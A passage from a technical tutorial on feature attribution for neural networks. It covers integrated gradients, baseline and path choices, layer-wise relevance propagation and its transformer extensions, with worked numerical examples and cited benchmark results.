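Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula because it satisfies certain axioms, properties they thought every attribution should have. They had first looked for an experimental test, but when a test gave a bad result, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the attribution, the network or the unnatural images the test created.

The axioms come from an older problem in economics. Suppose several departments share a phone system whose total cost depends on how much each one uses it. The Aumann–Shapley method increases every department's usage from zero in fixed proportion and charges each department for the extra cost its own increase causes at each moment. If the cost is the network's output and the usage levels are the feature values, this method is integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

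The better-known Shapley value adds the participants one at a time. Each pays for the increase in cost when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. The two methods can disagree, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, evaluated at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because the output equals that number all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each number 0.5, because the output rises only when the second of the two is added, and each number comes second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

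Both methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, and two further axioms, dummy and linearity. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates linearity with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. According to a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, which Sundararajan and colleagues adopt, only methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input, or average over such paths, satisfy all four axioms.

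Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight line by adding a symmetry axiom. It requires two features to get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry, by averaging over many paths, so the axioms alone are not enough to choose between it and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients takes less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and for the Shapley value, adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

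Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts how molecules react with a biological target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical contributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms and pairs of atoms. A functional explanation had led them to a flaw in the network's internal design.

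They also acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses. For example, the product x₁x₂ and the sum x₁ + 1.5x₂ both equal 6 at (3, 2), and with the baseline (0, 0) both get the contributions (3, 3). These contributions do not show that the effect of each input depends on the other in the product but not in the sum. Nor do they show that raising x₁ to 4 would increase the product to 8 but the sum only to 7.

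### How the baseline changes the answer

At (3, 2), the larger-of-two function has the contributions (3, 0) with the baseline (0, 0). With the baseline (0, 4), the line to the input consists of the points (3α, 4 − 2α). The second number is larger until α = 0.8, so the gradient is (0, 1) on the first 80% of the line and (1, 0) on the rest. The contributions are

IG₁ = (3 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.6

IG₂ = (2 − 4) × 0.8 = −1.6

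The contributions add up to −1 because the output falls from 4 at the baseline to 3 at the input. The second number's contribution was zero before and is now the larger one, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this dependence as an objection. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network with the same weights for the shifted images. In its first layer, they replaced each bias b with b − w·m, where w is the neuron's weights and m is the shift, which cancels the shift exactly.

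The two networks give the same output and the same gradient for every pair of corresponding images. Yet gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros each produced different heatmaps for the two networks. Kindermans and colleagues concluded that such methods are unreliable. They proposed a further axiom, input invariance, under which changing how the input is encoded should not change the explanation if the predictions stay the same.

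The same thing happens to the larger-of-two function if someone subtracts 4 from the second number before entering it and the network adds the 4 back. The input (3, 2) becomes (3, −2). A baseline of (0, 0) now stands for the original pair (0, 4), so the contributions change from (3, 0) to (0.6, −1.6).

One reply is that the two heatmaps differ because a baseline of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. The first heatmap therefore explains why the output differs from that for a black image, and the second why it differs from that for a white one. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, defend this reading for Shapley values, treating an attribution as a contrastive explanation, which explains the prediction for one input in contrast to chosen reference inputs.

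Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when the data is shifted, provided that the baseline shifts with it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states this as an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or unit. For example, a temperature should get the same contribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit if the baseline is the same temperature in both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the Aumann–Shapley method has this property. Consistent with this proof, Kindermans and colleagues got identical heatmaps from integrated gradients when they used the darkest pixel value in each encoding as the baseline. Gradient times input cannot be defended in this way because it has no baseline to adjust.

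Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, adding a faint drawing of a cat to every image and again cancelling it with the biases. The heatmap for a digit then contained a cat, even with the black baseline. The reply still holds formally, because the cat pattern is what the original black image looks like in the new encoding, and using it as the baseline would restore the old heatmap. But a user who receives only the second network has no reason to choose that baseline. A person would notice a cat in a heatmap but could easily miss a similar distortion in an audio or language model. The objection therefore shows that a user who knows too little about the encoding can choose a strange baseline without realising it, not that integrated gradients is inconsistent.

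### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero and no signal of its own. An output close to zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. This vector corresponds to no actual word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

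When the baseline is a black image, a black pixel has the same value in the baseline and the input, so the formula gives it zero contribution even if it belongs to the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this for a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal get no credit. The paper also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, a baseline of zeros gives this feature no contribution, although such a level would be fatal.

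A baseline of any other single colour also gives no attribution to pixels that match it. A blurred copy of the image partly avoids this problem, but it emphasises pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring changes those the most. Random noise can match the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get no attribution.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses many baselines instead of one, typically examples from the training data. For each of k samples, it draws a baseline x′ and a random fraction α between 0 and 1, and then averages:

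EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′))

If half the training data were the pair (0, 0) and half were (0, 4), the contributions at (3, 2) would be the average of (3, 0) and (0.6, −1.6), which is (1.8, −0.8). These add up to 1, the difference between the output of 3 and the average baseline output of 2.

The average needs more samples than a single line does. Sturmfels and colleagues found that even with 500 samples, the contributions came less close to the required total than those of integrated gradients with 500 points. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. An average output can also be an odd point of comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no actual input with that output. For example, a classifier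 whose outputs are all close to 0 or 1 may have an average output of 0.5.

Sturmfels and colleagues do not decide which baseline is best. If choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask, I would not expect one baseline to be best in general.

A rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with accepted applicants, while the bank's auditor may want one with the whole population. The choice of comparison is harder to justify for images because there is no obvious one.

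### Choosing a path

The path matters as well as its end points. From (0, 4) to (3, 2), one could change the first number completely before touching the second, or the other way round:

| Path from (0, 4) to (3, 2) | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.6 | −1.6 | −1 |
| First number changes first | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Second number changes first | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

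All four rows satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot help anyone choose between them.

Researchers mostly look for new paths to get cleaner heatmaps. The straight line from the black image to the photograph passes through regions where the gradient is erratic, and the integral accumulates this noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a path that adapts to the network. At each step, it changes the features with the smallest partial derivatives, which keeps the path away from steep regions for as long as possible.

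In the example, this rule would move the first number first, since small changes to it at (0, 4) do not affect the output. The contributions would be (0, −1). The first number would get no credit, even though it is the output at (3, 2). Avoiding steep regions can thus remove a real effect along with the noise, at least in a function this small.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose a path that depends on the image and the baseline but not on the network. They treat the difference between the two as a table of numbers and apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns:

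x − x′ = σ₁P₁ + σ₂P₂ + …

Each pattern P is the product of one column and one row of numbers, and its singular value σ measures its strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns mostly contain broad shapes, and the weakest contain fine texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns before the weak ones, so the network receives a rough version of the image first.

A parameter ω controls how much the patterns overlap. Pattern i starts to appear at

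sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. With the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears during the first 40% of the path. One with half its strength appears between 30% and 70%, and the weakest appear during the last 40%. With ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is the straight line again.

Kim and colleagues compared ten methods on three image datasets and three networks. Their main measure tracks the network's confidence as pixels are added to an image in order of their scores, and again as they are removed. A good attribution should make confidence rise quickly in the first case and fall quickly in the second, and the measure is the difference between the two results. For ImageNet the scores were:

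| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided path | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Path from blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral path | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, though one of the seven, on photographs of flowers, was almost a tie. It also did best when Kim and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images in a dataset and trained a new network on what remained. It took about 16% longer to compute than the straight line.

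The gains are large over the straight line but modest over the blurred path. Kim and colleagues prove that the strict version of their path, which adds whole patterns one by one, preserves as much of the image as possible at each level of complexity. They say this does not make the attributions faithful to the network. The method also depends on a property of photographs. In a pilot study on text, it came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when the overlap was large, so the coarse-to-fine order seems to offer little outside images.

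### What contributions do not reveal

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Such predictions can be wrong. For the larger-of-two function at (3, 2) with the baseline (0, 0), the second number has a contribution of zero, but raising it from 2 to 5 raises the output from 3 to 5.

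Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In their setting, a user sees one feature's contribution and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when that feature varies within a fixed distance of its current value. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear under mild conditions. Second, the baseline, or at least part of a distribution of baselines, lies outside the range of values in question. Third, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for each hypothesis, models that behave as the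 hypothesis describes near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Any rule for choosing between the hypotheses has one success rate for models that fit the first hypothesis and another for models that fit the second. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each rate on the model for which the rule does worst. Under the theorem, the two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin, which ignores the contribution, already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

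Two models with a single feature show why. Let f(x) = x and

g(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

with the baseline 0 and the input 1:

| x | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to equal the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, so nobody can tell from the contribution which way the output will move.

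The general proof works the same way. It starts with any chosen behaviour near the input, then changes the function further away until the output at the baseline gives the desired contribution. For a model with many features, the proof builds the function from separate single-feature parts, and linearity ensures that each part keeps its contribution.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what users can infer from their scores. In the models that the proof constructs, all complete and linear methods even agree on the contribution. Surveys sometimes describe this result loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, misstate it when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

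The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might still be regular enough for contributions to be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it reacted strongly. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the results hardly better than chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the test changed one pixel at a time and people usually read heatmaps for whole regions.

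The theorem does not undermine the use of contributions for their original purpose, which is to divide the difference from the baseline output among the features. It also leaves several ways to predict the effect of a change. Someone who knows that the model is linear can calculate its weights from the contributions. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable wherever it exists, and it distinguishes the two models above because the derivative is 1 for f and −1 for g.

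For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output cannot change faster than the input. With about 20,000 runs, a user can test whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits questions about a small watermark better than questions about a whole image.

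## Passing relevance back through the layers

Gradient times input and integrated gradients treat the network as one function and use its ordinary derivatives. Another family of methods also works backwards from the output to the input, but replaces the derivatives with its own rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the best known of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

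LRP starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is the output f(x) itself. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R_k among the neurons in the layer below. If R_jk is the share that goes to neuron j, the shares must add up to what neuron k had:

Σⱼ R_jk = R_k

The relevance of neuron j is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons above it:

R_j = Σₖ R_jk

The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, so the scores of the features add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at a junction without loss.

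Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints rather than by a formula, so many rules qualify, including bad ones. Suppose a neuron gets 4 from one input and −1 from another, and its output and relevance are both 3. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the inputs gives 2.4 and 0.6. These add up to 3, as conservation requires, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it reduced the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar case to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful.

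### Rules for dividing relevance

Let z_jk be the amount neuron j sends to neuron k, which is its activation times the connecting weight, and let z_k be the sum of these amounts plus the bias. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the amounts:

R_jk = (z_jk / z_k) × R_k

This becomes unstable when large amounts nearly cancel. With amounts of 100 and −99.9, the shares are 1,000 and −999 times the neuron's own relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k:

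R_jk = z_jk / (z_k ± ε) × R_k

This limits the shares, but some relevance is lost at each step. Biases also receive a share, so the feature scores need not add up to the output. The same is true of gradient times input.

The positive-contribution rule ignores negative amounts altogether. With z⁺_jk for the positive amounts, and 0 in place of the others, it is

R_jk = (z⁺_jk / Σⱼ z⁺_jk) × R_k

Two further rules lie between these extremes. The alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative ones, where α − β = 1. The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and then divides as LRP-0 does. For the neuron that gets 4 and −1:

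| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1, far larger than usual) | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| Positive contributions | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Users often apply different rules in different layers. Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with the positive rule in the hidden layers. If the heatmaps are unsatisfactory, they suggest trying more rules and keeping the one that does best on a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels from the image. This is a sensible way to choose a rule, but a good result on that test is no longer independent evidence for the heatmap, because the rule was chosen to do well on it.

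LRP is also fast. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) produced 204 explanations per second with LRP for the image network VGG-16, compared with about 6 per second with a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues derive the positive rule by applying a Taylor decomposition to each neuron separately instead of to the whole network. The rule can otherwise look arbitrary, since negative amounts affect a neuron as much as positive ones do.

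They assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k c_k, and that c_k is positive and constant. The relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the activations below, and it needs a root point where it equals zero. To find one, they leave every input with a negative weight as it is and shrink every input with a positive weight by the same fraction t, until the neuron's sum reaches zero. This happens at

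t = a_k / Σⱼ z⁺_jk

An input with a negative weight does not move, so its share is zero. An input with a positive weight moves by t × a_j, and the relevance changes at a rate of c_k × w_jk as it does. Multiplying the two gives

R_jk = c_k × w_jk × t × a_j = (z⁺_jk / Σⱼ z⁺_jk) × R_k

which is the positive rule. There is no remainder, because the neuron is linear between the root point and its current state.

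The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a relevance of 1 at the input (3, 2). Its root point is (2, 2), which differs from the input only in x₁, so x₁ gets all the relevance. If the root point were the origin instead, x₁ would get 3 and x₂ would get −2.

The derivation requires zero or negative biases. With a positive bias, a neuron can still be active after all its positive inputs have shrunk to zero, and the root point would then require negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. To continue one layer further down, the factor c_j must again be positive and constant. It is positive by construction but only roughly constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that c_j depends on a_j only through two nested sums, which weaken its effect.

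The direction of the search is also a choice, and other directions lead to other rules. For a first layer whose inputs can be any real number, Montavon and colleagues derive a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Under this rule, each input to the unit x₁ − x₂ would receive half of the unit's relevance.

### Two networks, two explanations

At the input (3, 2), the inner units of network A contribute 0.5, 0 and 2.5 to the output of 3, and these amounts are their relevance. Under the positive rule, the first unit, x₁ − x₂, passes its 0.5 to x₁. The third unit, x₁ + x₂, divides its 2.5 in the ratio 3 to 2, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 1, which makes the scores (2, 1). In network B, the unit x₁ − x₂ passes 1 to x₁ and the other unit passes 2 to x₂, so the scores are (1, 2).

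| Input | LRP-0, both networks | Positive rule, A | Positive rule, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |

The two networks compute the same function on these inputs but receive different scores, so the positive rule violates implementation invariance. The scores differ because each unit has its own root point. In B, one unit's root point is (2, 2) and the other's is x₂ = 0, and no single baseline corresponds to both. Approximation error does not cause the difference, because neither network has biases and the factor for the hidden units is exactly constant, at 0.5 in A and 1 in B.

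B's result is hard to defend as a functional explanation. The smaller number gets twice the credit of the larger one, even though the output is the larger number and a slight change to the smaller one has no effect. A's scores are easier to defend because, for every non-negative input, they equal the Shapley values with a baseline of zeros. But someone who sees only a heatmap cannot tell whether the network is built like A or like B.

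The same scores seem more useful as information about the mechanism. Network B starts from x₂ and adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds it, and the scores (1, 2) are these two amounts. Bach and colleagues wanted relevance to reflect what the neurons send each other during classification. On that view, identical scores for A and B would hide a real difference in how the networks compute their outputs.

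They are still a poor record of the mechanism. Consider a third network, which averages B with a copy of B whose inputs are swapped:

0.5 [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)] + 0.5 [ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁)]

B gets the same scores as A for all non-negative inputs, although it has no unit that adds the two numbers. If two networks compute the same function but get different scores, they must differ internally, but networks with equal scores may also work differently. The relevance of the hidden units, (0.5, 0, 2.5) in A and (1, 2) in B, gives more information about how the networks work than the feature scores do.

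Montavon and colleagues used network A to make a separate point about continuity. Moving the input from (3.01, 3) to (3, 3.01) barely changes the output, but the gradient times input attribution jumps from (3.01, 0) to (0, 3.01). The positive rule's attribution changes only from (1.51, 1.5) to (1.5, 1.51).

### DeepLIFT and the link to gradients

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, passes back differences from a baseline. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the input z′ of every nonlinear function σ. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of σ with the ratio

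[σ(z) − σ(z′)] / (z − z′)

For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, so the contribution of x is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients gives the same result, but this method needs only a single backward pass.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that LRP with the epsilon rule has the same form. If ε is negligible, it equals the input times a modified gradient, in which σ(z)/z replaces each derivative σ′(z). For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The epsilon rule therefore reduces to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, which is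 why LRP-0 gives (3, 0) for both A and B. The epsilon rule also equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0.

For other nonlinear functions, the results can differ greatly. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the derivative never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids.

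DeepLIFT is closer to integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two agree within any single layer. Over several layers, DeepLIFT multiplies the average derivatives of each layer, while integrated gradients averages the product of the derivatives, and the results generally differ. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests. The approximation failed for a recurrent network that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT also lost completeness.

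### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes the ordinary backward pass only at the ReLUs. A ReLU lets the signal through only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal arriving from above is positive. The earlier deconvolutional network method requires only the second condition.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a derivative of 1 at x = 0.5, but guided backpropagation gives x a score of 0 because the signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Raising x increases the output by weakening a unit that lowers it, and the rule discards effects of this kind. Wang and colleagues note that neither method can identify features that count against a class.

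Grad-CAM keeps the ordinary gradient but stops early, at the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of activations A_k. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to obtain a weight ω_k, and then computes

heatmap = ReLU(ω₁A₁ + ω₂A₂ + …)

Suppose two channels have two positions each. If their activations are (4, 0) and (1, 3) and their weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is (1, −3) and the heatmap is (1, 0). In ResNet-50, the grid has only 7 by 7 positions, so Grad-CAM can locate an object but not individual pixels.

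### Why some rules ignore the later layers

The positive rule has a more serious problem than the one that A and B reveal, because relevance passed down through several layers can end up with almost the same distribution wherever it started. For example, a network might have a stack of identical layers with two neurons each, where the first neuron always passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second neuron passes 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, its distribution five layers down is (0.572, 0.428). If it all starts at the second, the distribution is (0.570, 0.430).

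Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that this happens generally. The positive rule multiplies one table of non-negative shares per layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of such tables approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list into the same pattern, differing only in scale. The last layers, which largely determine the predicted class, can then hardly affect the heatmap. For one photograph, the positive rule gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

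To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random lists of relevance values and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On two large image networks, almost all the modified methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP-0, which both let positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, its results converged as well.

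This undermines the view that LRP scores explain the mechanism, because scores that barely depend on the later layers cannot show how the whole network reached its decision. LRP-0 keeps the information from those layers but is as noisy as the gradient, while the rules that produce cleaner heatmaps tend to lose that information.

Combining rules helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the final layers together with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the final layers could then change the brightness of whole regions but not the detail within them. In ResNet-50, the problem remained. They concede that this may not matter for every application. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local detail may be all a user needs.

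*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a rival explanation for this insensitivity, based on alignment between the attributions and the input. It reports three experiments in which its theory predicts the methods' behaviour better than earlier theories do.

### What had to change for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and the standard LRP rules do not suit several of their operations. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value from each token. They multiply queries by keys to score every pair of tokens, turn these scores into weights with a softmax, and average the values using those weights. Normalization layers keep the numbers at a steady scale.

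*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention and normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. They treated the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values and a token gets no credit for directing attention to another token.

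Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore derived rules for the remaining operations.

For the product x₁x₂ at (3, 2), gradient times input attributes 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which is twice the output of 6. AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so each gets 3.

For the softmax, with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and output relevance Rᵢ, the new relevance is

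xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

If the inputs to a softmax are 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has relevance 1 and the second has 0, the first input gets 0.27 and the second gets 0. The rule assigns the remaining 0.73 to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax has positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. They report that earlier attempts to enforce strict conservation in softmax layers often led to numerical instability.

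Normalization divides each number in a list by a measure of their overall magnitude. Doubling every number leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input gives scores that sum to nearly zero. If a layer divides the numbers 3 and 4 by their root mean square, the first output is 0.85, but the two inputs' scores for that output are 0.54 and −0.54. Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant, as does AttnLRP, which assigns the full 0.85 to the first number.

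The rule for products again violates implementation invariance. At (3, 2), the function x₁²x₂ equals 18. A network that computes it as (x₁x₁) × x₂ gets the scores (9, 9), and one that computes it as x₁ × (x₁x₂) gets (13.5, 4.5). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (12, 6) for both.

### Results on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on an image transformer and several language models. For the first three columns below, they replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the difference between the two effects on the model's output. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer. Higher values are better in all five columns.

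| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

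AttnLRP scores best or ties for best in every column, but the new attention rules explain only part of the gain. On images, AttnLRP also uses the gamma rule, and adding that rule to the older LRP method raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules made the greatest difference on Mixtral, which has extra softmax layers that route tokens to different parts of the network. The question test assumes that a model relies only on the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true.

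Later work has found further gaps. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that marks token order. This omission violates conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between LRP and the simpler test of removing one token at a time.

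Every new architecture has so far needed new rules. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for Mamba models, an alternative to transformers for long texts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove the need for new rules by attaching them to the elementary operations that software records for automatic differentiation, instead of to whole layers. LRP also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed ones.

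Some researchers also use LRP to estimate sensitivity. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute LRP scores of a forecasting model over many inputs and uses the result as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. This substitution depends on the averaging, because LRP scores and derivatives can rank features in opposite orders for a single input, as they did for the linear model 2x₁ + 5x₂.

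AttnLRP also gives scores to the neurons inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it continued with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was most active on sentences about cold temperatures. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, and the model then placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much "Arctic" depended on the first neuron alone.

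## Which features people can understand

The methods described so far all score the coordinates of a model's input. Montavon and colleagues also require these coordinates, or features, to be interpretable. They consider images and texts interpretable, but not word embeddings.

### Pixels, words and sound waves

A neural text classifier works with word embeddings, each of which often has several hundred numbers. If the 57th number in the embedding of "horse" had a contribution of 0.2, nobody could say what the model had responded to, because nobody knows what a high value of that number represents. People can read an attribution for a text only because someone has added up the scores within each embedding and assigned the total to the word.

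People can understand an image as a whole, but not the individual pixels that are its features. A brightness of 0.4 in row 80, column 112 means nothing to a person. Someone looking at a heatmap therefore has to do part of the interpreting, by grouping its bright pixels into an ear or a copyright tag.

Readability also depends on the reader. Samek and colleagues explain a network's prediction that a concrete sample will be weak. The sample's low cement content and young age count towards weakness, and its high blast furnace slag content partly offsets them. Anyone understands "cement" and "age", but only a specialist can judge whether the model is right about the slag.

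Sound is a harder case for the tutorial's definition. A recording is a list of air-pressure values, which people easily understand by listening. But they have to look at an attribution, and *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) notes that heatmaps over a waveform are hard to interpret. Users often find the sound's frequencies easier to inspect.

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes how to move the scores from a waveform to its frequencies. A Fourier transform converts the waveform into the strengths of its frequencies, and the inverse transform converts them back exactly. The inverse can therefore be added as a first layer without changing the network's outputs. LRP then carries the scores back through this layer to the frequencies.

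A "sound" with only two values shows what this achieves. Let a be their average and d half their difference, so that

x₁ = a + d, x₂ = a − d

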